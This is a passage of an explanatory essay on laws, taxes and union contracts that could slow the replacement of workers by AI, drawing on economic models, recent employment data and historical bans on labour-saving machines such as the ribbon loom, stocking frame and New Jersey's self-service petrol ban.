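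Some workers have won limits on automation through bargaining, without a new law. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent and must follow its policies. The actors' 2023 contract requires consent and payment for digital replicas of performers.

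The contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts is stricter. It runs until September 2030 and bars port employers from introducing fully automated equipment, defined as equipment that works without human involvement. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment, subject to workforce protections.

Unions enforce these contracts through grievances and arbitration, and can threaten to strike when a contract is up for renewal. Unions also know more than a labour department about who used to do which task. But a contract binds only the employers that sign it, and most private-sector workers in the US have no union. A customer service agent without a union, for example, can't stop the employer from handing calls to a chatbot.

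### Dismissal cases in China

Chinese tribunals have ruled against companies that dismissed employees because AI could do their work. These rulings interpret general employment law and do not ban replacing workers with AI. Article 40 of China's Labour Contract Law allows an employer to dismiss someone when a "major change in objective circumstances", such as a forced relocation or a natural disaster, makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on a new one.

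In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a case in which a company had switched from manual collection of map data to AI and dismissed an employee surnamed Liu, citing a major change in circumstances. The arbitrators held that adopting AI did not qualify as such a change because it was the company's own business decision, which it could foresee and control. They found the dismissal unlawful and held that the company owed compensation. A Hangzhou court reached a similar result in a case publicised in 2026, after an employee surnamed Zhou refused a transfer to a job with much lower pay.

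A company can still replace people legally by negotiating paid departures, letting fixed-term contracts expire or leaving jobs empty when people resign. Article 41 also allows larger layoffs because of major technological innovation, provided the company first tries to change employees' contracts and still needs to cut staff. It must then consult the union or the employees and report its plan to the labour authorities. The rulings make it more expensive to dismiss an individual abruptly, which may slow some replacements, but the company in the attrition example would have had no dismissal to defend in court.

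### Taxes on AI

The most direct tax on displacement would charge an employer for each worker it replaced. State Senator Michelle Hinchey, who wrote New York's AI Labor Information Act, initially proposed a tax on companies that cut their workforce because of AI. She dropped it because it was unclear where the money would go. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked on the revised bill, objected that companies should not be penalized for adopting technology that makes them more productive. The tax would also have faced the attribution problem, with more at stake for employers, because each job they attributed to AI would have raised their tax bill.

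The federal AI Tax and Work Protection Act mostly avoids that problem by taxing the sale of AI. An AI company would pay on the value of the tokens it sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, so it could not shrink its bill just by pricing tokens low and charging for a subscription. The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) also presents the tax as a way to offset the tax advantage companies gain by automating a job.

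The tax rate would rise with unemployment, but Casar's summary of the bill gives neither a starting rate nor the unemployment levels that would trigger an increase. Tying the rate to unemployment means the government need not prove what caused the unemployment, but a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax. If AI did cause the unemployment, the rate would rise after many employers had already automated.

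Whether the tax would save a particular job depends on how much cheaper the AI is. Suppose an employee costs $50,000 a year and software that does the same work costs $10,000. If the seller passed on all of a 10% tax, the software would cost $11,000 and the employer would still buy it. The tax would have to reach 400% to make the costs equal. If the software cost $48,000, a 10% tax would make the employee cheaper. A modest tax would therefore mainly protect jobs that AI can do only slightly more cheaply than people.

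Tokens are also a poor measure of displacement. A student who asks for help with an essay may use as many tokens as a company that automates an insurance claim. A more efficient model could replace more workers while using fewer tokens, and its seller might then owe less tax. Taxing revenue instead when that would raise more money reduces this problem but still doesn't distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them.

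Employers could avoid the higher prices caused by the tax in two obvious ways. First, they could run an open-weight model, which a company can download and operate on its own computers. Casar's bill taxes the company that deploys such a model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The company in the attrition example could say that it adopted the model to answer customers faster and never planned to cut staff, so the attribution problem returns. Second, employers could move work abroad. An insurer could send claims to a foreign contractor that uses AI bought outside the United States, and the tax would not apply unless it also covered imported services. American workers could then lose jobs they might otherwise have kept.

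According to CBS News, Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax digital advertising revenue at 5%, excess profits at 50%, and AI usage at a rate CBS does not give. The revenue would go into a fund that could pay to retrain displaced workers. Only the usage tax would directly make it more expensive to replace an employee with AI. The advertising tax has little to do with that decision, and the excess profits tax would apply after AI companies had made their sales.

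Both bills would take money from companies that train frontier AI, so the security argument applies more readily to these bills than to rules about layoff notices or checkout staff. A 50% tax on excess profits could leave those companies less money to spend on their next models, even if it saved no jobs.

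## Whether delaying automation makes people better off

A tax or limit that slows automation deprives employers and their customers of the savings for as long as it lasts. Economists give two main reasons why the delay may still be worthwhile. It can spare workers a sudden loss of income, and it can give society time to learn whether a technology is harmful before it becomes irreversible. Someone certain that a call centre's chatbot is harmless might still want to delay it to protect the agents' incomes. The main reason for waiting periods for frontier models is the hope of learning whether the models are harmful.

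### A worked example

Suppose an insurer could automate 1,000 jobs at once and save $10 million a year. Each year, 10% of its current staff leave voluntarily and lose nothing by leaving. Each worker it dismisses loses $150,000 over a lifetime, through months without pay and lower wages afterwards.

If a law makes the insurer delay automation by a year, 100 people leave voluntarily, which avoids $15 million in losses at a cost of $10 million. In the second year, only 900 of the original staff remain, so 90 leave and the benefit is smaller.

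| Year of delay | People who leave voluntarily | Losses avoided at $150,000 each | Losses avoided at $80,000 each | Savings forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $15.0 million | $8.0 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 90 | $13.5 million | $7.2 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 81 | $12.2 million | $6.5 million | $10 million |
| 4 | 73 | $10.9 million | $5.8 million | $10 million |
| 5 | 66 | $9.8 million | $5.2 million | $10 million |

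At $150,000 per person, delay is worthwhile for four years, with a net gain of about $11.6 million. The insurer then dismisses the remaining 656 people. At $80,000, even the first year of delay costs more than it avoids. The break-even point for the first year is $100,000 per person.

The law could instead let the insurer automate each post when its holder leaves. Automating a post would save $10,000 a year, while keeping its holder for another year avoids an expected loss of $15,000 (10% of $150,000). These figures are the same every year, so waiting would be worthwhile until the last of the original staff had left. This phased approach costs less than a blanket delay because the insurer doesn't refill posts it plans to abolish, but nobody new gets a job there.

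The example counts a dollar saved by the insurer and a dollar lost by a clerk as equal, though the clerk may need it much more. It ignores interest, lower prices for customers, and the people the insurer would hire during a blanket delay and dismiss at the end of it. It also ignores that a foreign competitor might automate at once and take the business. Finally, it assumes that each dismissed clerk loses the same amount, but a clerk with four years' warning could retrain and lose less, while one dismissed at the same time as clerks at every other insurer would probably lose more.

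### Workers who cannot borrow

Economists who favour taxing automation usually want to reduce inequality and accept some lost output in return. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that slowing automation can be worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about equality. In their model, displaced workers need time to move to a new occupation, often through unemployment or retraining, and cannot borrow enough against their future earnings to support themselves in the meantime. A dollar in the early years after displacement is worth much more to them than to their former employer. Employers ignore this when they decide how much to automate, so they automate too quickly.

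Beraja and Zorzi fitted a fuller version of the model to US data, including wages by occupation since 1980. In the model, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years without a tax on automation, and within 22 years under the best tax. That tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

In the revised version of Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation*, slowing automation gives workers in automated occupations the equivalent of a 0.80% increase in consumption. Workers in other occupations lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, so the overall gain is 0.20%. The 2022 draft put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much. Both versions support slowing automation, but an estimate that fell this much between drafts is a weak basis for setting a particular tax rate.

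### Workers who cannot retrain

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models a different difficulty: people choose between routine and non-routine work before their first job and can never switch. In the paper, "robots" means anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, so the term can include software.

The government would like to support routine workers, but it sees only people's incomes, not their occupations. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, some highly paid workers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between routine and highly paid workers, which weakens this incentive and lets the government give routine workers more. The best tax rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It then drops to zero, because by then the workers who chose their occupation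 before the policy began have retired.

Younger people get less protection in this plan because they can still avoid routine work, and a promise of support would draw some of them into jobs that are about to disappear. But a temporary tax on automation may be hard to end, because every later government will face a new group of workers stuck in routine jobs and will be tempted to extend the tax for them. Young people who expect an extension also have less reason to avoid routine work.

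### How large a robot tax should be

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, work out the best robot tax mainly from how robots change wages at each level of income, with few assumptions about how robots and workers combine to produce things. Their central assumption is that the government must tax people with the same income alike, whatever work they do. If it could make a tailored payment to each person who lost out, the best robot tax would be zero.

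Costinot and Werning's April 2022 draft put the best tax on robots between 3.78% and 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports a lower published range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. That range is based partly on a study of the US from 1990 to 2007, which found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then does less to widen inequality. An earlier draft of *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* concluded that technological progress is always welcome, even when a government has limited tools for sharing the gains.

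These three models support small taxes, and in the two that follow workers over time, the tax is highest in the first decade or two and then disappears. Representative Casar's token tax, by contrast, would have a rate that rises after unemployment does.

None of the three sets of estimates uses data on generative AI. Where AI is far cheaper than an employee, taxes this small would not prevent automation, and neither would a low token tax. Generative AI can also do work that these economists would have called non-routine, such as programming, so the people who need protection may not be the routine workers in the models.

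A tax's effect on automation depends on the kind of tax as well as the rate. *The AI Layoff Trap*, a 2026 paper on companies' incentives to automate, shows that a proportional tax on profits doesn't change their decisions, because if automating a task earns more than leaving it to a person, it still earns more after the government takes the same share of either profit. A charge on each unit of automation does change the comparison.

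### Learning before it is too late to go back

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a society should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but might turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors will not be able to switch back. Their example is a school system that comes to depend on chatbots and cannot remove them after discovering that students learn less.

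A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [ Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ) ]

The left side is the immediate gain, which is the sector's output with the new technology (αQₙ) minus its output with the old one (Qₒ). The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. It depends on the probability that the technology is harmful (μ), the yearly rate at which that harm would appear (λ), the chance that the sector could not switch back (η), and the size of the loss, shown in brackets. The size of the loss is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage (δQₙ) exceeds its own output, both discounted at the rate ρ. The growth rates of the old and new technologies are gₒ and gₙ.

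As the new technology improves, the gain on the left increases. Each year without a disaster also lowers μ, so adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, an average wait of 20 years for the harm to appear, a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and damage worth one to five times a sector's output. With these numbers, if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old, the condition is met in about 3% of sectors after 20 years and in more than three-quarters after 40.

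In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40 if the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be worth less than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman include mass unemployment among the possible harms, but ordinary office automation, such as an insurer's claims software, is unlikely to do enough damage for their argument for extra caution to apply.

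Companies bear only part of the damage from AI, so they adopt it too early. A tax on AI use could correct this if regulators knew enough to set a rate for each sector. Otherwise, they could let sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely and make the riskiest ones wait.

### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger simply because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms may appear only when people use the technology. In that case a delay can postpone the learning as well as the harm.

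Suppose a system brings benefits of $1 million a year but has a 60% chance of also causing $2 million of damage a year, and a year of full use would show whether it does. The expected first-year loss is $200,000. If the employer can remove a harmful system afterwards, there is a 40% chance of gaining $1 million in the second year. Even counting next year's money at 90% of its value, that chance is worth $360,000, which is more than the expected first-year loss, so the trial makes sense. If the employer cannot remove the system, the expected loss over two years is $380,000. Gans shows that a smaller trial can sometimes make sense even when the system cannot be removed.

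An employer that automates a call centre can switch off the chatbot in a day, but if it has dismissed the agents and closed the building, it may need a year to rebuild the service. A law could therefore allow a trial of automation on condition that the employer keeps enough trained staff to reverse it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers learning both from using a technology and from waiting. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company chooses how far to scale up and pays nothing.

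Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed cap gives society the best worst-case outcome, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows, it may have seen a warning sign or be waiting for more information, and society also benefits from that caution when nobody can withdraw the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, only the speed cap gives the regulator no reason to rewrite the rules later. Robot taxes of the kind Rebelo and colleagues propose don't have this advantage.

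A speed limit might allow the insurer to automate 10% of its posts in the first year, and more in the second if the displaced clerks had found comparable work. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits and how to enforce them. They also say the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems seems premature in hindsight, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. But they note that slowing down can also be worthwhile because it gives governments time to write laws and researchers time to make the technology safer.

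### Evidence on employment in 2025 and 2026

The case for sparing workers sudden losses is stronger if AI is already causing them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such losses in records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

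They found no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

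The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly assists workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the data do not show how much.

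Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied companies that had adopted AI in 41 countries. They used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from January 2021 to March 2026, according to Kishan (2026), in *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles*. At companies adopting AI, senior employment rose by 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell by 3%. Companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so this comparison doesn't establish whether AI caused the changes either. But it shows the same split between junior and senior workers in many more countries.

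AI's effect on the whole labour market is small so far. Fortune (2026) reports that employment in the most exposed US occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to April 2026, while it grew by 0.1% in the least exposed. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, calculated that if the whole decline in employment among young, exposed workers had become unemployment, it would have added only 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate since November 2022. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

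New jobs may also take longer than lost ones to appear in the data, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues. The paper's estimates for the AI era are too imprecise to show how many new jobs have appeared. In one comparison between industries, the extra jobs at newly opened workplaces since late 2022 came to 5.69% of 2019 employment. The standard error was 5.72, so the true figure could easily be zero.

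Few experienced workers, then, seem to have suffered the kind of loss that Beraja and Zorzi's tax would soften. That could change quickly, and a government that waits for clear evidence may act only after most of the dismissals have happened. For now, people looking for a first job have the most to lose.

### Costs to newcomers, patients and customers

Many rules that protect existing employees do nothing for people looking for a first job, and some leave them worse off. If the insurer may automate a post only when its holder leaves, its clerks keep their jobs but applicants have no openings to apply for. A blanket delay is better for applicants while it lasts, because the insurer must keep hiring, but those recruits lose their jobs when it ends. A legislature that wants to help young workers would do better to subsidise their hiring or training than to forbid dismissals.

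Delay also harms people outside the workplace. If the delayed software reads medical scans instead of insurance claims, some patients will get a diagnosis later. The hospital's forgone savings do not include that loss. Even the possibility of stricter law can discourage invention. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

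In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, when a technology grows very quickly, nearly all of its benefits lie in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of the total. But the model has a single household that lives forever, whereas a patient who dies during the delay gets none of the later benefits. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for software that saves an insurer some money than for software that saves lives, unless the medical software might itself be dangerous.

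### Paying workers instead

A government could let employers automate at full speed and compensate the people who lose their jobs. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that it would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation about $20,000, in present value, to match what that worker gains from their tax. They consider this expensive because the total would be orders of magnitude more than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade. But that only shows how little the US spends on such workers. It would be more useful to compare the cost of the payments, including the harm done by the taxes that fund them, with the output that faster automation would add.

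Severance pay would put the cost on the employer. If the law required the insurer to pay $150,000 to each person it dismissed, the insurer itself would face the calculation in the table. Ignoring interest, it would wait four years and then pay about $98 million to the 656 people who were left. If each worker's true loss were $80,000 and the law set the payment at that amount, the insurer would automate immediately and pay $80 million. The legislature would still have to estimate what a dismissal costs a worker, but it wouldn't need to know how much the insurer could save.

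If employers owed severance only when AI replaced a worker, they would have the same reason to blame weak sales instead that they have on layoff notices. Requiring severance for every dismissal would remove the need to prove the cause, but employers might hire fewer people because dismissing them would cost more.

Longer unemployment benefits, like those in Senator Wyden's bill, avoid that problem because the state pays, whatever the reason for the layoff. They also help with the main difficulty in Beraja and Zorzi's argument, since a clerk who receives benefits for a year needs to borrow less. In Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft, slowing automation still brought important gains even when social insurance was generous, so a government might reasonably do both. Neither severance nor benefits based on past wages would help a graduate whom no insurer ever hired.

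## Earlier laws that protected jobs from machines

A restriction on automation helps workers only if it lasts and the work doesn't move elsewhere. Governments have restricted labour-saving machines for centuries. Some of these laws stayed in force for generations, but many did little except send the machines to another town or country.

### Bans on the ribbon loom

Karl Marx's *Capital* lists bans on the ribbon loom, which let one person weave several ribbons at once. Leiden began using the loom in 1629, and the town council prohibited it after ribbon weavers rioted. The Dutch States General restricted it by several decrees from 1632, then allowed it under certain conditions in December 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676. An imperial edict of 1685 forbade it throughout Germany, and Hamburg's senate had it burnt in public. Emperor Charles VI renewed the edict in 1719, which suggests that people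 had been ignoring it. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

Weavers and their guilds wanted these bans, but town councils and territorial rulers had to enforce them, and those authorities had no power over Basel, in Switzerland. Basel's guilds also resisted the loom, but ribbon merchants, many of them Protestant refugees from France and the Netherlands, won the right to use it and to employ home workers in the countryside, according to Tafeljura's *Was Haeuser verraten* (2024). Their looms wove up to 16 ribbons at a time. The Historisches Museum Basel dates the city's first successful copy of a Dutch loom to around 1670 and says the loom gave Basel's weavers an edge over their French competitors.

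Basel later led the European market in silk ribbon. The bans probably kept the ribbon loom out of some German workshops for decades, but weavers there had to compete with cheap ribbon from places that used it. One German king eventually let guild ribbon-makers use the loom because they could not keep up with foreign dealers.

A more violent story about the loom is harder to believe. An Italian abbé, Lancellotti, wrote that the mayor of Danzig had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned to protect the weavers' jobs. Lancellotti attributed the story to a man who had seen the machine there about 50 years earlier. Marx repeated it more than two centuries later. Associated Press (2013) calls the story a legend and dates the invention to 1579, the year Lancellotti wrote the account.

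### William Lee's stocking frame

The best-known story of a ruler blocking a machine is doubtful. In 1589, the Englishman William Lee invented the stocking frame, a knitting machine. Queen Elizabeth I supposedly refused him a patent because the machine would take work from her poor subjects and make them beggars.

Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) traces the story to an 1831 history by the trade union leader Gravenor Henson. Henson relied on the recollections of old stocking makers who had started their apprenticeships more than a century after the supposed meeting. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Nations Fail* (2017), the historian Joan Thirsk found no documentary evidence for the queen's reply. Henson also wanted the government to regulate the stocking industry to protect workers' living standards, so the story of a queen who put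 knitters first gave him a useful precedent.

Even in Henson's version, Elizabeth had a second reason to refuse. A patent would have given Lee the sole right to make stockings by machine for the whole country, when Parliament was growing angry about royal monopolies on goods such as salt and iron. She says she might have granted a patent for silk stockings, which would have affected few people.

The machine remained legal after Lee was refused a patent, and he stayed in business in London until 1608, when he agreed to make stockings in Rouen, France. After he died there, his brother brought seven operators and their frames back to England. Merchants and Mechanics puts the number of frames at 400 to 500 in London by 1644 and 14,000 in England by 1750. The lack of a patent may have helped the frame spread, since anyone who could build a frame was free to use it.

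### The Luddites

English cloth workers had some legal protection from machines. A statute of 1551 banned gig mills, which raised the nap on woollen cloth. Clothiers in Gloucestershire used gig mills anyway for much of the eighteenth century, while workers in parts of Wiltshire and Yorkshire kept them out by threatening strikes and violence. When workers asked the courts and Parliament to enforce the statute in the early 1800s, employers replied that it was obsolete and had been written for a different machine. Parliament suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* explains that Parliament had also banned trade unions in 1799, which left workers with few legal ways to bargain.

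The Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Framework knitters there objected to low pay, untrained workers and employers who used frames to make shoddy stockings, but not to the stocking frame itself, which was more than 200 years old and provided their living. In Yorkshire, the Luddites attacked shearing frames, which did replace skilled workers. Henson promoted a bill to regulate the knitting trade. The House of Commons passed it in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it.

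The government responded to the attacks by sending about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and Parliament made breaking stocking frames a capital crime in 1812. According to Atlas Obscura, dozens of Luddites were hanged. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

Machine-breaking intimidated some employers and won some knitters better pay for a while, but it did not bring back the old laws. After Lancashire weavers rioted against power looms in 1826, some local manufacturers tried to introduce a minimum wage, but the government would not enforce it.

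The workers' fears were reasonable. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider presents the British Industrial Revolution as a case in which technology caused large-scale, long-term unemployment. Many economists doubt that this has ever happened.

### Frey's argument about rival states

Rulers who had once banned machines later sent soldiers to defend them. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that before the Industrial Revolution, rulers gained little from machines that replaced workers and feared that displaced craftsmen would riot. In Frey's account, competition between states made rulers fear foreign rivals more than their own workers, because a country that fell behind in industry could lose trade, then tax revenue and eventually wars. Manufacturers, who profited from the machines, also gained political influence.

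After rioters destroyed cotton machines in Lancashire in 1779, the county's magistrates resolved that banning the machines in Britain would only lead other countries to adopt them, which would harm British trade.

Other historical work raises several difficulties for Frey's account, including one about timing. Merchants and Mechanics notes that almost constant war among European states in the seventeenth century gave English kings and Parliament a common interest in a strong economy. German rulers faced the same dangers, yet the emperor banned the ribbon loom in 1685 and renewed the ban in 1719. Rivalry was therefore not enough to make rulers accept a machine, at least not quickly.

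Historians also disagree about how far guilds blocked new technology. Epstein (2009), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argues that guilds helped inventions spread because they trained apprentices and because skilled workers carried techniques from town to town. In *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800*, edited by Epstein and Prak (2008), Ulrich Pfister found that guild training gave people the skills that the ribbon loom needed to spread, even where guild members resisted it. But comparisons between regions suggest that guilds held technology back overall. By 1782, for example, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy took place in small areas outside guild control.

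France is also hard to explain by rivalry alone, because it had at least as much reason as Britain to fear falling behind. The historian Jeff Horn has argued that French governments after the 1789 revolution were too afraid of their workers to impose machines by force, as Britain did. A simpler explanation for Britain's choice is that property owners controlled Parliament and most workers could not vote, so Parliament would probably have defended the mills even without a foreign rival.

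Frey's argument is an early version of the security argument against slowing AI, and it applies to rules about jobs. Cotton machinery mattered to the state because cotton exports brought in money that could pay for ships and soldiers. The same reasoning might apply today to a rule that made a large export industry uncompetitive, but it has little bearing on one that keeps cashiers in grocery stores.

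### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machinery

While Parliament protected machines at home, it tried to stop other countries from getting them. A 1718 law punished anyone who recruited skilled artisans to work abroad, and artisans who ignored an order to return could lose their property in Britain. Later laws banned the export of textile machinery, tools and plans. Manufacturers wanted to keep their lead over foreign competitors. Some workers' leaders, including Henson, also wanted to restrict the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines.

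*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on skilled workers leaving the country as a precedent for regulating AI. It relies on a 1977 history by David Jeremy, which found that people frequently smuggled out machines and blueprints between the 1780s and the 1840s, and that skilled workers left despite the ban. Smugglers could send machinery in pieces to evade customs searches, and mechanics could memorize designs. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and helped build a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island.

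Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. Between those years, a British mechanic could legally move to France and build machines that British companies were barred from exporting there.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of industrial technology. That is hard to prove, because continental Europe did industrialise later than Britain, and nobody knows how fast it would have done so without the bans. But the economic historian Robert Allen, whose argument Merchants and Mechanics summarises, attributes the lag to prices. Labour was expensive in Britain compared with energy and capital, so labour-saving machines were worth more there than on the Continent. The bans may have delayed particular factories by a few years, but they did not keep the technology in Britain.

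Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to stop AI from causing explosive growth, which they define as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. They expect potential profits to give companies and governments strong reasons to evade or repeal restrictions, and falling training costs to make enforcement harder. However, they accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact. Even a five-year delay, which would hardly change their forecast for the century, could allow a 60-year-old clerk to keep working until retirement.

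The British bans are also a less useful guide to AI restrictions that don't depend on secrecy, such as a law requiring a human teacher in every classroom. Britain was trying to keep knowledge inside the country after thousands of people had learned it.

### Twentieth-century restrictions that lasted longer

US railway unions persuaded many states to pass full-crew laws, which set a minimum crew size for trains. A 1907 Arkansas law required a crew of at least six on most long freight trains, even those with automatic couplers and air brakes, which had reduced brakemen's work. States enforced these laws with fines. The unions argued that larger crews were safer, and the railways called the extra jobs wasteful.

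Diesel locomotives made the dispute worse, because they had no coal fire for a fireman to tend. In 1963 Congress ordered arbitration to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let the railways eliminate most firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels, mostly by not replacing firemen who left. Voters repealed full-crew laws in California in 1964 and in Washington State in 1966, after campaigns by the railways. The Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas laws in 1968, ruling that legislators could decide whether the safety benefit was worth the cost. By the early 1990s, union contracts had reduced most freight crews to two.

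Full-crew laws preserved some jobs for decades after the technology changed. The laws lasted partly because a railway could not move its Arkansas track to another state. However, each extra worker made it harder for the railway to compete with trucks for freight.

#### The 1960 longshore agreement

For years, the dockworkers' union on the US West Coast enforced rules that required employers to use more workers than they needed or to handle the same cargo twice. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the union gave up many of these rules and let employers introduce new machinery. In return, employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the machines.

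The agreement sped up automation and gave workers a share of the savings. It was extended in 1966 and expired in 1971, when disputes over pay and over who would handle shipping containers helped cause a strike of more than four months. The agreement gave casual and partially registered workers much weaker protection than fully registered men, and it did nothing for people who might have become dockworkers later.

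The union could win these terms because it represented dockworkers along the whole US Pacific coast, so a shipping company that disliked the terms in San Francisco would have faced the same ones in Seattle. East Coast dockworkers used similar bargaining power to win their current contract, which keeps out fully automated equipment.

#### New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. Station owners were the main group calling for the ban. Irving Reingold had opened a large self-service station in Hackensack and was selling petrol for about three cents a gallon less than his competitors, who asked the legislature to stop him. The law's official purpose was fire safety, and the state's highest court upheld it in 1951.

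Self-service later became normal in the rest of the country, which undermined the safety argument, but New Jersey's ban survived. Station attendants kept their jobs, and many drivers liked the service. Economists have estimated that the ban adds a few cents to the price of a gallon, but the state's low petrol tax made this hard to notice for many years. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951, loosened it in stages for rural areas, and ended it statewide in 2023.

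New Jersey's ban on self-service gas pumps clearly delayed their adoption. Drivers who want to pump their own gas have to leave the state, and few will drive 40 miles to save a dollar. The ban is also easy to enforce, because inspectors can see who is pumping the gas.

#### The British Locomotive Acts

The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles on British roads to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. It required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878 and freed light vehicles from most of the rules in 1896, as motor cars were becoming practical and their owners lobbied for change.

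Parliament had practical reasons to restrict the steam engines of the time, which frightened horses and were heavy enough to damage roads and bridges. The law also benefited railways and horse-drawn transport, and people often describe it as an attempt to protect them. The crew requirement made road vehicles much more expensive to run. California's vetoed bills would have done the same to driverless trucks by requiring a person on board. The acts probably held back British motoring in the early 1890s, when French and German companies were already selling cars. They cannot have delayed it by the full 31 years, because for most of that time there were no practical cars to buy.

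### Local work and tradable work

These cases suggest that a restriction works better when customers have to buy the service where the law applies. Work is tradable if someone elsewhere can do it and send the customer the result, as Basel's weavers did with ribbon, and local if the worker or machine has to be near the customer.

| Restriction | How long it lasted | Could customers avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
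| English ban on gig mills | 1551 to 1809 | Yes, by buying cloth from counties that ignored it |
| Dutch limits on the ribbon loom | About 1629 to 1661 | Yes, by buying ribbon made elsewhere |
| German ban on the ribbon loom | 1685 to 1765 in Saxony | Yes, by buying foreign ribbon |
| British bans on exporting skills and machinery | 1718 to 1843 | Yes, through smuggling and emigration |
| Locomotive Acts | 1865 to 1896 for light vehicles | Not on British roads |
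| US full-crew laws | 1907 to the 1960s or later, depending on the state | Partly, by using trucks |
| New Jersey's self-service ban | Since 1949 | Only by driving to another state |

Germans could buy ribbon woven on the banned loom throughout the ban, while drivers in New Jersey still can't find a self-service pump. The dates alone don't support the pattern, because the ban on gig mills lasted more than 250 years, far longer than New Jersey's ban has so far. But a law can remain on the books long after people stop obeying it, so what customers could buy shows the difference more clearly.

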